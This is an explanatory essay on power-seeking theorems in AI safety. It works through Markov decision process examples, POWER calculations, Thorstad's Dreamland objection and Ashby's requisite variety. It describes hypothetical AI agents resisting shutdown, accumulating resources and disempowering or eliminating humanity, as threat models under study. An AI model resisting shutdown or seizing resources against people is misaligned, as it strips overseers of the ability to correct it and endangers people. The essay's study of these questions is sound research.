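# Power-seeking theorems: would a power-seeking AI keep the world's options open or simplify the world?

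## The question and the concepts it needs

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about how an agent acts if it pursues its goal as well as possible. An agent is anything that chooses actions based on a goal, and the agents that prompted this work are future AI systems. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many model worlds, and for most of the goals an agent could have there, the best course of action keeps a wide range of future states within reach. "Most" here means at least half of the ways of assigning the same set of rewards to the world's states. It doesn't predict which goals engineers will give a machine.

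Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the power-seeking theorems about what a powerful AI would do to its surroundings. Some expect it to preserve the variety of the world, while others expect it to get rid of anyone who could limit it.

The preservation reading starts from the fact that irreversible acts remove options. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot moving through a room with a vase in it. While the vase is whole, the robot can still bring about futures with a whole vase or a broken one; once it smashes the vase, only futures with a broken vase remain. Their result therefore suggests that for most goals the best policy does not break the vase immediately. Losing a species or a language is similarly irreversible, so an AI that gains from open options would seem to have the same reason to preserve them. However, Turner and colleagues wrote only about a navigation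 task and about not breaking the vase immediately, so extending the example to a planet is the reader's own inference.

The removal reading starts from the fact that other agents, unlike objects such as vases, can close off an AI's options. An operator can switch it off, and a rival can take energy or land that it needs. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents which maximise their long-run average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could. They also conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes how this could lead to catastrophe. The best way for a superintelligent agent to secure its power might be to wipe out or enslave humanity, so that humanity could not threaten that power later. He reports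 this as one possible step and does not defend the whole argument. The step is not a theorem either, and Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking policies disempower other agents.

The mathematics is compatible with either view. The disagreement is about how to account for other people, because they supply much of the world's variety and are also well placed to stop an agent from carrying out its plans.

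### States, actions and rewards

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards. A robot vacuum cleaner in a small flat can serve as an example. The hall has one door to the kitchen and one to the living room, and the study lies behind the living room. A *state* is a complete situation at the model's level of detail. Here the robot is either off or in one of the four rooms, so there are five states. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as staying put, going through a door or pressing its own off button. *Transition probabilities* give the chance that an action in a given state leads to each possible next state. If the living-room door sticks one time in ten, the action "go to the living room" succeeds with probability 0.9 and leaves the robot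 in the hall with probability 0.1.

A *reward function* gives each state a number, which the agent collects for every step it spends there. Suppose the kitchen has reward 1, the study has reward 2 and everywhere else has reward 0. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and an *optimal policy* is one that gives the agent the highest total reward. In that total, a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the *discount rate* γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the doors always open, a robot that goes from the hall to the kitchen and stays there collects γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which sums to γ/(1 − γ). The study is one step further away, so going there and staying is worth 2γ²/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 the kitchen is worth 9 and the study 16.2, so the optimal policy is to go to the study. At γ = 0.25 they are worth about 0.33 and 0.17, so the robot does better to stay in the kitchen.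 As γ approaches 1, the length of the journey stops mattering and only the long-run average reward counts. Turner and colleagues' conclusion about deactivation applies in that limit.

An *end state* is a state in which the agent can remain forever. Every room is an end state for this robot. So is "off", which the robot can never leave. Researchers often represent shutdown this way. The off state has a reward like any other, and if that reward were 5, the optimal policy would be to switch off at once. In this model, shutdown is bad for the agent only because it loses access to states with better rewards.

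An MDP also has only one decision-maker, which matters a lot for the removal reading. A toddler who sometimes presses the off button appears in the model as a probability of moving from a room to "off", and a faulty battery could have the same probability.

### Instrumental convergence

The theorems try to make an older idea precise. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He wrote that without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines, copy itself and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims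 help with so many different final goals that a broad range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Tarsney lists self-preservation, resources, information and keeping one's options open among the usual examples of such aims, and thinks many if not all of them are forms of power. Turner and colleagues defined a numerical measure of power, POWER, which is roughly the best reward attainable from a state, averaged over many reward functions.

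Philosophers dispute the thesis. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some aims are convergent but doubts that power is one of them, and Thorstad argues that the existing theorems do little to support fears of catastrophe. Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the claim about power but expects it to have limited use for prediction, because we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals.

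### Variety and the two routes to control

The word "variety" comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, defines the variety of a set as either the number of distinguishable elements in it or the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in bits. The letters c, b, c, a, c, c, a, b, c, b, b, a have a variety of three. A pack of cards has a variety of 52, or 5.7 bits. A set whose members are all alike has a variety of zero bits. The count depends on the observer. Two semaphore arms with eight positions each make 64 combinations, but an observer too far away to tell which arm is which can distinguish only 36.

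Ashby used this to find a limit on control, which he presented as a game played on a table of letters. Player D, the source of disturbance, picks a row. Player R, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R needs it to be *a*.

| | R picks left | R picks middle | R picks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| D picks row 1 | b | a | c |
| D picks row 2 | a | c | b |
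| D picks row 3 | c | b | a |

R can win every time by choosing the middle column against row 1, the left against row 2 and the right against row 3. Without the right column, R cannot win against row 3, where only *b* and *c* remain.

The general result needs one condition, that no outcome occurs twice in the same column. Each column can then supply a given outcome for one row at most, so a regulator with *c* columns facing *r* rows cannot hold the number of different outcomes below *r/c*. Nine disturbances against three responses leave at least three outcomes. In logarithms the division becomes a subtraction:

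V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator can hold the outcome at a single value only if its responses have at least as much variety as the disturbances require. Ashby points out that the law is a fact about how one can arrange outcomes in a table, so no new device could overturn it.

A popular version of the law drops the condition and says that a regulator must always match the full variety of its disturbances, which is wrong in general. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, by Heylighen and Joslyn on Principia Cybernetica Web, subtracts a further term from the right-hand side for buffering, meaning variety that dies away without any response from the regulator. In Ashby's example, a tortoise's shell reduces a great range of blows and bites to a negligible disturbance. Heylighen and Joslyn's example is a bacterium that copes with complex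 surroundings through two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

Ashby's table shows that R can gain control by changing either term of the subtraction. Suppose R has lost the right-hand column. R can add to its responses by recovering that column, or it can prevent D from ever playing row 3, in which case the left and middle columns are enough to secure an *a* every time. The two repairs work equally well under the formula, so an agent that could do both would have to compare their drawbacks. Gaining responses need not hurt anybody. Cutting disturbances at their source simplifies the environment, meaning that it leaves the world with fewer possible or actual states. If the source is a person, this involves doing something to that person. A shell or a wall is gentler because it blocks the disturbance without affecting the source.

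Ashby does not propose the harsher route, in which the regulator imposes regularity on the world by force. He states the law for disturbances whose variety is "given and fixed". For a regulator much smaller than the system it faces, he considers lowering the standard of success, enlarging the regulator, and discovering that the disturbances vary less than they seemed to because some of them occur together. Such a discovery does not change the world. He also says little about a second regulator with aims of its own. He sketches several regulators competing inside one machine, and remarks that the links between the theory of regulation and game theory have yet to be worked out.

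### Three kinds of variety

Ashby warned that a single set can have several varieties at once, and that failing to identify each separately causes confusion. A collection of cars has one variety in age, another in horse-power and another in colour. Whether something moves also depends on what one measures. When a searchlight tracks an aircraft, its angle to the ground varies widely while its angle to the aircraft stays at zero. We therefore can't say whether a power-seeking AI would preserve "variety" until we specify which variety we mean.

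*Reachable variety* is the range of future world states that an agent could still bring about, and it is what "keeping options open" refers to. *Realised variety* is the range of states that the world actually passes through or contains once the agent has acted. A third kind is the variety that *other actors* contribute through their own choices. Other actors are any people, groups or AI systems whose choices affect which states the agent can reach.

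One of these can increase while the other decreases. For example, a robot and a tenant might share a room with four lamps, each either on or off. The robot controls two lamps and the tenant controls the other two. The robot leaves its lamps in whichever combination earns it the most reward, while the tenant uses all four combinations of hers over a week.

| What the robot does | Settings the robot can choose between | Patterns that occur during the week | Settings that come from the tenant's choices |
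|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the room as it is | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Takes over the tenant's two switches | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Installs two more lamps for itself | 16 | 4 | 4 |

Taking over the switches multiplies the robot's reachable variety by four and reduces the other two counts to one, or zero bits. The robot can now make sixteen patterns but permanently keeps one. Installing lamps gives it the same sixteen settings and takes nothing from the tenant. A proof that agents favour the larger number in the first column would therefore not settle whether the tenant should expect a takeover of the switches or new lamps. That depends on matters such as the price of lamps and whether the tenant can interfere with the robot's switches.

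The example also shows why the vase is weak evidence about how an agent will behave in the long run. An agent with a fixed goal has a use for an option until it has made its choice. After that, it may have no use for the option, and then it no longer has that reason to spare the vase.

### The cases

Seven cases follow. The first is a small world with a fork, where the theorem about options is easiest to see. The second adds a large region where the agent can do no harm. The third is a universe of separate regions with resources in them, the fourth is about agents with random desires, and the fifth is about a human and an AI who share a grid. The sixth is a thought experiment about an actor that can close off the agent's options. The seventh covers laboratory experiments in which researchers rewarded trained agents for predictability, open options or survival.

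Two questions apply to each of them: what happens to variety, of whichever kind, and what happens to other actors. For the second question, removal and restraint are easy to confuse. Removing another actor ends its existence or its agency, while restraining it takes away only its ability to close off the agent's options. For example, a robot restrains a tenant when it puts a cover over its own off button but leaves her free to do anything else she likes.

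## A small world with a fork: what the theorem says about options

Turner and colleagues illustrate their results with a world of eight states, small enough to check by hand. The agent starts at a fork, where it can go left, go right or shut down. Going left takes it through an entrance to a room with two spots, L1 and L2. It can stay at L1 indefinitely, but from L2 it has to step back to L1. The room on the right also has an entrance and two spots, R1 and R2, and the agent can stay at either one indefinitely. If it shuts down, it can never leave that state. After its first move, the agent can't return to the fork or cross between the rooms.

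Going right therefore offers every option that going left does, plus the option of staying at the second spot. Turner and colleagues derive from this one difference that, for most goals, going right is at least as good a first move as going left.

### An option is a whole path

To compare the two rooms exactly, they need a way to count options, and they use *visit distributions*. A visit distribution gives, for each state, the number of times a policy takes the agent there, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards:

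f(x) = Σ γ^t · Pr(the agent is in state x at step t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Suppose an agent starts at L1 with γ = 0.9. If it stays there, it makes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 discounted visits to L1. If it alternates between L1 and L2, it makes 5.26 discounted visits to L1 and 4.74 to L2. The total is 1/(1 − γ) = 10 either way, so the choice of policy only affects how those visits are divided among the states. The policy's value is the sum of each state's discounted visits times its reward.

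An agent at L1 has two possible visit distributions, since it can stay there or alternate with L2. At R1 it has three, because it can also move to R2 and stay there. After shutdown it has only one. Turner and colleagues ignore paths that could never be the single best choice under any rewards. Alternating between R1 and R2 is such a path, because it earns a mixture of the two states' rewards, and staying at the better one earns at least as much. Alternating between L1 and L2 can be the single best choice, because the agent can't stay at L2.

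Counting reachable states would miss the difference between the rooms. From L1 the agent can be in either of two states at any later step, and the same is true from R1, so both have a reachable variety of one bit. This count is the simplest case of *empowerment*, a measure from information theory. Turner and colleagues reject empowerment for this purpose because it requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead, and because it can give two states the same score even when one allows more control over the whole sequence of future states.

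Their own measure, POWER, uses the rewards that an agent could collect:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can get from state s under the reward function R, and E is the average over the distribution of reward functions the analyst has chosen. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control. The weights on all later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

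Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues then obtain these values:

| State | POWER | At γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| L1 | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.59 |
| R1 | 2/3 | 0.67 |

After shutdown the agent gets a single draw, which averages 1/2. At R1 it can settle at the better of two spots, and the higher of two uniform draws averages 2/3. L1 falls between these because the agent can visit L2 only every other step. On one step it gets the better of the two rewards, and on the next it must take L1's reward. L1's formula is therefore the discounted average of 2/3 and 1/2. For a very short-sighted agent, L1 is as good as R1 because only the next step matters.

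A similar calculation gives the fork a POWER of about 0.81 as γ approaches 1. Going right lowers this to 0.67, because the agent can no longer reach the left room or shutdown. Turner and colleagues define power-seeking by comparing actions, so going right counts as seeking more POWER than going left, even though it leaves the agent with less POWER than it had at the fork.

### The swapping argument

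The ranking in the table depends on the distribution of rewards. If the analyst is certain that the agent gets a reward of 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else, shutdown has the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore use *permutations* to make a claim that doesn't depend on favouring one set of goals.

A reward function for this world is a list of eight numbers, one per state. A permutation assigns the same eight numbers to the states in a different order. The complete set of reorderings is the *orbit* of the reward function, and it has 40,320 members if all the numbers differ. A quantity *f* is at least as large as a quantity *g* "for most" reward functions if, in every orbit,

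(number of members with f > g) ≥ (number of members with f < g)

Ties count for neither side. The full definition covers probability distributions over reward functions. A single reward function is the special case where the analyst is certain of the goal.

A small orbit shows what the definition requires. Suppose two of the eight states have reward 1 and the other six have 0. There are 28 ways to choose the two states, and at γ = 0.9 the best first moves are as follows:

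| Best first move | Reward functions, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Right | 10 |
| Left | 8 |
| Left or right, equally good | 3 |
| Shut down | 7 |

Right beats left by 10 to 8. Turner and colleagues prove that left can't beat right in any orbit, whatever the eight rewards are and however far-sighted the agent is. The proof swaps the rewards of the two entrances, of L1 and R1, and of L2 and R2, and leaves the rewards of the fork and shutdown unchanged.

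Every path on the left has a twin on the right, with the same timing. If the agent could earn some amount by going left, it can therefore earn at least that much by going right after the swap. Swapping twice restores the original rewards, so the same holds the other way round: whatever the agent could earn on the left after the swap, it could already match on the right before it. Now take any reward function under which left is strictly better than right. Then

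right after the swap ≥ left before the swap > right before the swap ≥ left after the swap

and so right is strictly better than left after the swap. Shutdown keeps its reward throughout. If going left was at least as good as shutting down before the swap, going right is at least as good as shutting down after it.

The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so each of the 8 members of the orbit that favour left has its own partner among those that favour right. Right must therefore have at least 8. It has two more, which reward L2 together with either R1 or R2. In these two cases the agent prefers right because it can stay on the rewarded spot and collect the reward at every step, while L2 would give a reward only every other step.

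Proposition 6.9 generalizes this argument for two actions at a fork. Proposition 6.6 applies the same reasoning to states. If the paths available from one state include a copy of all the useful paths from another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions of reward functions. If the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, swapping them leaves the distribution over reward functions unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. The inequality then holds without the "for most" qualifier, which is why R1 has more POWER than L1 in the table.

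The guarantee is weaker than the word "most" suggests, because it allows draws. If only one of the eight states has a reward, three members of the orbit favour right, three favour left and one favours shutdown. The eighth rewards the fork itself, which the agent will leave whatever it does. Turner and colleagues add that right must sometimes win the comparison, because the right room has a useful path with no counterpart on the left.

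The argument also depends on a close match between the two sides. If the corridor on the right were one step longer, the twin of each left-hand path would arrive a step late, and its visit distribution would no longer be a copy of the original's. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that worlds rarely have symmetries this exact.

### The long run, shutdown and the vase

A longer corridor makes no difference to an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, because that average depends only on the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. From the fork, the agent can settle into six long-run patterns. It can stay at L1, R1 or R2, stay in shutdown, or alternate between the two spots in either room.

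Theorem 6.13 compares sets of such patterns. Suppose one set contains a copy of another, and the remaining useful patterns share no states with either. For most reward functions, the best long-run pattern is then at least as likely to lie in the larger set. Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single end state. If the agent can reach at least one other end state, most reward functions make it at least as good to finish somewhere else. The proof again swaps rewards, this time only between those two end states.

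The corollary covers shutdown in the world with the fork. Direct calculation shows that, with independent uniform rewards, the best long-run pattern is in the right room about 47% of the time, in the left room about 29% and in shutdown about 24%.

The corollary concerns where the agent stays, so it doesn't rule out brief visits to other states. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can idle in the centre of a room. For most goals, the best policy doesn't keep the robot on that exact spot for ever, but the robot may well pass through it. But the agent can't leave shutdown once it enters, so for most goals the best policy avoids it.

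The paper's larger example is the video game Pac-Man, with its usual rules of movement but not its usual score. In the position described, going left runs Pac-Man into a ghost and leads to a single "game over" state, while going elsewhere keeps thousands of long-run patterns available. The corollary implies that not going left is best under most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, although most of those assignments look nothing like the real score. The ghosts are part of the rules of movement here, so the example doesn't show what the agent would do with rivals it could remove.

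The vase example from the opening section relies on Proposition 6.9, which compares first moves. The robot has a much stronger reason to avoid breaking the vase immediately than to keep it whole in the long run. Suppose the room has ten places where the robot can stop. Since the vase can be whole or broken, there are twenty possible end states, and ten remain after the robot smashes it. If all twenty rewards differ, the highest one belongs to a state with a broken vase in exactly half of the permutations. A robot that maximises its average reward will therefore eventually break the vase for half of the goals in the orbit.

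Even the reason not to break the vase immediately depends on the damage being permanent. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A robot that could perfectly mend the vase in one step would therefore lose almost no POWER by breaking it. By extension, an AI that could quickly recreate a species from stored records would have little POWER-based reason to keep the living animals. The better an AI is at restoring things, the less reason it has to preserve them, which weakens the hope that a very capable AI would preserve the world for the sake of its options.

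### Why the most powerful route can be a detour

Optimal agents sometimes take the route with less POWER. Turner and colleagues show this in an appendix, with a world in which the agent can go north or north-east. Under independent uniform rewards and average reward, the state to the north has a POWER of 3/4 and the state to the north-east has 2/3. Yet going north-east is optimal two thirds of the time, and going north only a third.

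The northern state gives access to three end states, and the north-eastern state to two of the same three. Their POWER values are therefore 3/4 and 2/3, the average highest value of three and two uniform draws. A railway passenger faces a similar choice between a hub with trains to three cities and a direct line that serves two of them. The hub offers more destinations, but it's a detour for any passenger who doesn't want to go to the third city.

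Theorem 6.13 avoids this problem because it compares separate sets of long-run patterns. At a fork with no way back, going towards the larger set gives the agent more POWER and is optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues think such forks are fairly common wherever actions are irreversible. If the agent can reach the same destinations by several routes, the theorem predicts where it tends to finish but not how it gets there.

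### One known goal needs one end state

Suppose an agent stands at a hub one step from 100 end states, none of which it can leave. Its reachable variety is 100, or 6.6 bits. If rewards are independent and uniform, the hub's POWER is the expected value of the highest of 100 draws, which is 100/101, or about 0.99.

If the agent knows its reward function, it compares the 100 rewards, goes to the state with the highest reward and stays there. The world then remains in one state, so its reachable and realised variety in the long run are both zero bits. The agent would lose nothing if the other 99 states had become unreachable before it moved, and it would give them up for any extra reward.

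Now let one of the 100 end states be shutdown. If all the rewards differ, shutdown has the highest reward in only 1% of permutations, so the agent avoids it in the other 99%. Each agent goes straight to the state with the highest reward under its own goal, which is usually not shutdown. "Keeps options open" describes what agents do across many goals and is not a motive of any one of them, though an observer who watched many such agents might think they all wanted to keep their options open.

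The rule about alternating paths leads to a similar conclusion about realised variety. An agent that can stand still in any state has no long-run need to move, because an average of several rewards is never higher than the best of them. An optimal agent would then settle in a single state, unless several tied for the highest reward. A goal that rewards change itself would be an exception, but the modeller would first have to include some history in each state, so that "the lamp has just changed" became a state of its own.

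### When an agent does have a reason to wait

An agent has a real reason to keep options if it will learn something before it has to choose. Suppose it stands at the hub but will find out its reward function only tomorrow. If it has to choose an end state today, all of them look alike and it can expect 1/2. If it can wait until it knows the rewards, it can pick the highest, and with *n* options left it can expect n/(n + 1):

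| End states still within reach tomorrow | Expected reward per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.909 |
| 50 | 0.980 |
| 100 | 0.990 |

Turner and colleagues use the general principle in their proofs that choosing after learning the goal is worth at least as much, on average, as choosing before. Here waiting is worth up to 0.49 per step, and an agent that doesn't know its goal would turn down a good offer to settle early.

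However, the table suggests that this motive protects variety only weakly, because most of the benefit comes from the first few options. Going from 100 end states to 50 lowers the agent's expected reward by only about 0.01 per step, so it would destroy half of them for a slightly larger gain elsewhere. The result depends on the distribution of rewards. If exactly one of the 100 states were worth 1 and the rest nothing, and the agent didn't yet know which, losing half of them would lower its expected reward by 0.5. Uncertainty protects variety well only if the agent thinks that a few unknown things may matter enormously and that nothing else could replace them. It also protects only things that matter under at least one of the agent's possible goals.

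Uncertainty about the world works the same way. A robot may know that it needs to reach its charger but not which of two rooms the charger is in. Until it finds out, it has a reason to avoid locking itself into either room. That reason disappears once it knows where the charger is.

In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) tries to use this motive. He describes a game in which an AI doesn't know the objective at first and a human communicates it later. To play well, the AI has to maximise its expected performance over all the objectives it considers plausible, which means not ruining its chances of achieving any of them too early.

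The AI itself has to be uncertain about what it is already trying to achieve, and uncertainty among its designers isn't enough. In Turner's example, a robotic factory assistant with a badly specified reward function breaks expensive equipment before the designers can correct the function. The robot is optimising its current reward function, so even if it could foresee the correction, it would have no reason to preserve the equipment for a goal it would only have later.

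Turner therefore has the designers supply the reason, using a method called *attainable utility preservation*. They reward the agent for its task and penalise it for changing its ability to pursue a range of other goals. The hope is that an agent which remains able to pursue these goals will also remain able to pursue the correct one. Turner reports that in small simulated worlds this produced cautious but effective behaviour, even when the other goals were randomly generated. This is evidence that designers can build an agent that preserves options, whereas the theorem is about agents with no such penalty.

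### The limits that the theorem's authors state

The proofs assume a world with a finite number of states and an agent that can see everything that affects its choice and follows an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues point out that most real tasks are only partly observable and that trained policies are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to generalise, but write that the results don't mathematically prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

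POWER assumes that the agent acts optimally, which is a demanding assumption. Turner and colleagues note that some policy has the reader buying the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say the reader has the power to win the lottery. They define a second version of POWER based on the best policy the agent actually knows. Their example has five end states, two of which can each be reached only by finding one action among an astronomically large number of useless ones. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2 at the start. An agent that has found the three easy end states has 3/4, and one that knows all five has 5/6. The agent gains power by learning about the world, without changing or removing anything in it.

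The count also weights every permutation equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good reward functions and that some permutations may be more likely in practice. Later theorems replace optimal policies with a wider range of decision procedures. Turner later became much more critical of the original framework. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post about these results, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects that it gives a very unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning.

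### What the states contain

Each state describes the whole world, but the proofs use only the number of states and the connections between them. The proofs would be the same whether every state contained a thriving city or none contained a living thing.

For example, suppose one road leads to a car park and another to a valley, with no way back from either. At the car park, the agent could arrange the cars in 100 ways and keep any arrangement for ever. In the valley, it could keep the land in any of ten conditions, each with a different mixture of woodland, rivers and villages. The car park has 6.6 bits of reachable variety and the valley has 3.3. Theorem 6.13 implies that the car park is the better destination for most goals, because the 100 arrangements include a mathematical copy of the ten conditions. Most people would find more variety in any one condition of the valley than in all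 the arrangements of cars.

Change within a single future doesn't add options either. A forest left to itself may pass through millions of states as plants grow and animals move. But leaving it alone is one policy with one visit distribution, so it counts as one option, just like parking a car in a particular space and leaving it there. Leaving a town alone also counts as one option, if the modeller represents the inhabitants' decisions as probabilities.

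A more detailed description can change the result. If the modeller treats each arrangement of trees as a separate state, and the agent could choose any arrangement and keep it, the valley might have far more end states than the car park. Most goals would then lead the agent to the valley, but it would go there to fix the trees in one arrangement.

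## A large harmless region: how counting states decides the result

The number of end states in the valley depended on how finely the modeller described its trees. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, bases an objection to the theorem on the same kind of dependence. In the world with the fork, he replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

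The theorem behind the right room's advantage over the left also implies that, for most goals, entering Dreamland is at least as good a first move as entering either room. Three dream states are enough for this, provided that the agent can also stay where it is. One matches the entrance to the right room and the other two match R1 and R2, so Dreamland has an equivalent of every path on the right.

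The effect grows with the size of the region. Suppose Dreamland has *k* end states, and an agent that maximises its average reward could otherwise stay at L1, R1 or R2. If all the rewards differ, the highest of the *k* + 3 falls on each end state equally often across the permutations. The share of goals that lead to Dreamland is therefore *k*/(*k* + 3):

| Dream end states | Share of goals that choose Dreamland |
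|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary shutdown) | 25% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 7 | 70% |
| 27 | 90% |
| 297 | 99% |

The formula ignores the option of alternating between L1 and L2, which lowers these shares by less than two percentage points if rewards are independent and uniform.

Dream states are also easy to add. A simulated room with thirty lamps, each on or off, has more than a billion settings. If the outside world offered a million end states, the simulated room would still contain the best state in 99.9% of permutations.

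Thorstad gives shutdown more than one state, and so does *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024). The paper examines how fragile an agent's willingness to accept shutdown is, and it models shutdown as a set of "safe states" that the agent can't escape.

### Thorstad's dilemma

Defenders of the theorem could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. Thorstad replies that the danger would then be easy to remedy, because designers could teach their agents about Dreamland and let them count sheep. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), which gives an earlier version of the argument, he explains that this matters because showing that AI poses a significant existential risk requires finding "durable" threats, meaning ones that people can't easily fix.

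Alternatively, defenders could say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the dream states are and value them all about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply but thinks that making it means giving up the counting argument. If an agent treats a billion dream states much as it would treat one shutdown state, the number of states doesn't determine what the agent does. We then can't infer much about whether it will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

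The remedy is harder than Thorstad suggests. A factory robot that goes off to count sheep is harmless but useless. Its designers would adjust its goal until it preferred to work, which would rule out the goals that lead to Dreamland. Suppose they also keep an ordinary off button. Among the permutations in which no dream state is best, shutdown is still best in only a quarter, the same share as without Dreamland. Dreamland would divert agents with randomly assigned goals, but not agents whose designers had selected them for useful work.

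The other half of the dilemma is harder to answer. It applies even if Dreamland is not a practical safety measure, as long as Dreamland is a case in which nobody would trust the count.

### How many ways are there to be off?

The robot vacuum cleaner from the opening section has the same problem without any imaginary region. Its model had four rooms and one "off" state, so shutdown had the highest reward in a fifth of the permutations. But the robot could switch itself off in any of the four rooms. If the modeller records which room it is in, the same robot in the same flat has four "off" states and four "on" states, and the share rises to a half.

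Turner responds to this type of objection in *MDPs are not subjective*. He imagines someone claiming that one state in a diagram is really a million states that look similar to us. If so, an agent that went there could choose among a million final states, and the theorem would imply that agents tend to go there. Turner once concluded from such cases that the theorems depend on subjective modelling assumptions. He now thinks this was a mistake, because the agent's implementation and the dynamics of the task determine the model.

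He is right that the modeller can't add options at will. Extra states add options only if the agent can choose between them, which is why a forest left to itself counted as one option. In a video game, the program also determines which situations exist and what each button does.

For the robot in the flat, Turner's answer presumably means asking whether the robot's reward depends on where it switches off. An engineer could look that up, but nobody can do so for an AI that doesn't exist yet, so anyone who applies the theorem to such a system has to guess the description. Where the implementation is known, its designers have already decided how many states shutdown has, so they could have included a Dreamland.

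Some ways of describing the world remove the result altogether. *MDPs are not subjective* discusses one that unrolls the world into a tree with the same number of branches everywhere, which gives all states the same POWER. This could happen if each state included a record of every button the agent had pressed, even buttons that did nothing. With two buttons and ten steps to go, 1,024 complete records are possible. Whichever button the agent presses first, 512 remain, even if that button shuts it down. Counting then gives no reason to avoid shutdown. But most of the goals in the orbit are now about the record of button presses, and few people would ever give a machine such a goal.

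### Variety inside and outside a simulation

In Dreamland, the agent's reachable variety also doesn't depend on the variety of the world around it. An agent in a simulation with 1,000 settings has about 10 bits of reachable variety, whatever is happening outside. In Thorstad's version, the outside world is safe from the agent because the agent can't leave and its dreams are harmless.

An agent that has not yet entered the simulation might first change the world to get a better simulation. Suppose it can leave a forest standing and run a simulation with 1,000 settings, or burn the forest to power one with 10,000. Either way, it can keep any setting forever. If all the rewards differ, the best end state requires burning the forest in 10,000 out of every 11,000 permutations of the rewards, or about 91%. Burning the forest raises the agent's reachable variety from 10.0 to 13.3 bits. The living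 forest doesn't affect the comparison because it is the same in all 1,000 states where it survives.

The theorem is therefore compatible with an agent that leaves the world alone and with one that depletes it to enlarge its own simulation. Which happens depends on what the simulation needs from the world, and we can't infer that from the number of dream states.

### What permutations say about a single agent

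Thorstad has another objection, which would apply even if everyone agreed on the list of states. He describes an agent in the original world with the fork. The agent values shutdown at 3, each of the two spots in the left room at 2, each of the two spots in the right room at 1 and everything else at 0, so it shuts itself down. If we swap the values of shutdown and one of the right-hand spots, the agent goes right, and if we swap the values of shutdown and one of the left-hand spots, it goes left.

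These eight values can go with the eight states in 1,680 different ways. For an agent that maximises its average reward, the results are as follows:

| Shutdown, compared with the other long-run patterns | Arrangements, out of 1,680 |
|---|---|
| Better than all of them | 321 |
| Tied for best | 149 |
| Worse than at least one | 1,210 |

But the agent has and acts on only one of these arrangements. Thorstad calls facts about the others "motivationally inert", because they tell us little, if anything, about what this agent will do. He thinks the most natural way to make them relevant is to treat them as a claim about luck, that a slightly different design or training environment could easily have given the agent one of the other arrangements. On this reading, if we train many such agents, we should expect many of them to avoid shutdown.

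Thorstad doubts that the other arrangements could have come about so easily. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. With the values swapped, he would rob her, and perhaps some people have such values. But he denies that he could easily have been such a person, given how people learn their values. He then adds blackmail and murder as options. Of the 24 ways to assign the four values, 18 make a crime the best choice, but the extra options do little to raise the chance that he commits a crime.

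Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this in a footnote acknowledging that some permutations may be more likely than others. They call their equal weighting the *counting measure* and recommend it as a guide only "in the absence of prior information". They still worry that reward functions which don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to specify, even for designers who try.

The footnote acknowledges that a share of permutations is not a probability. To get a probability, we need to know how much more likely design and training make some permutations than others. In Thorstad's example, a small bias would be enough to make shutdown the likelier preference. If training made each of the 321 arrangements that favour shutdown four times as likely as each of the others, the agent would be more likely to prefer shutdown than something else.

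### Retargetability

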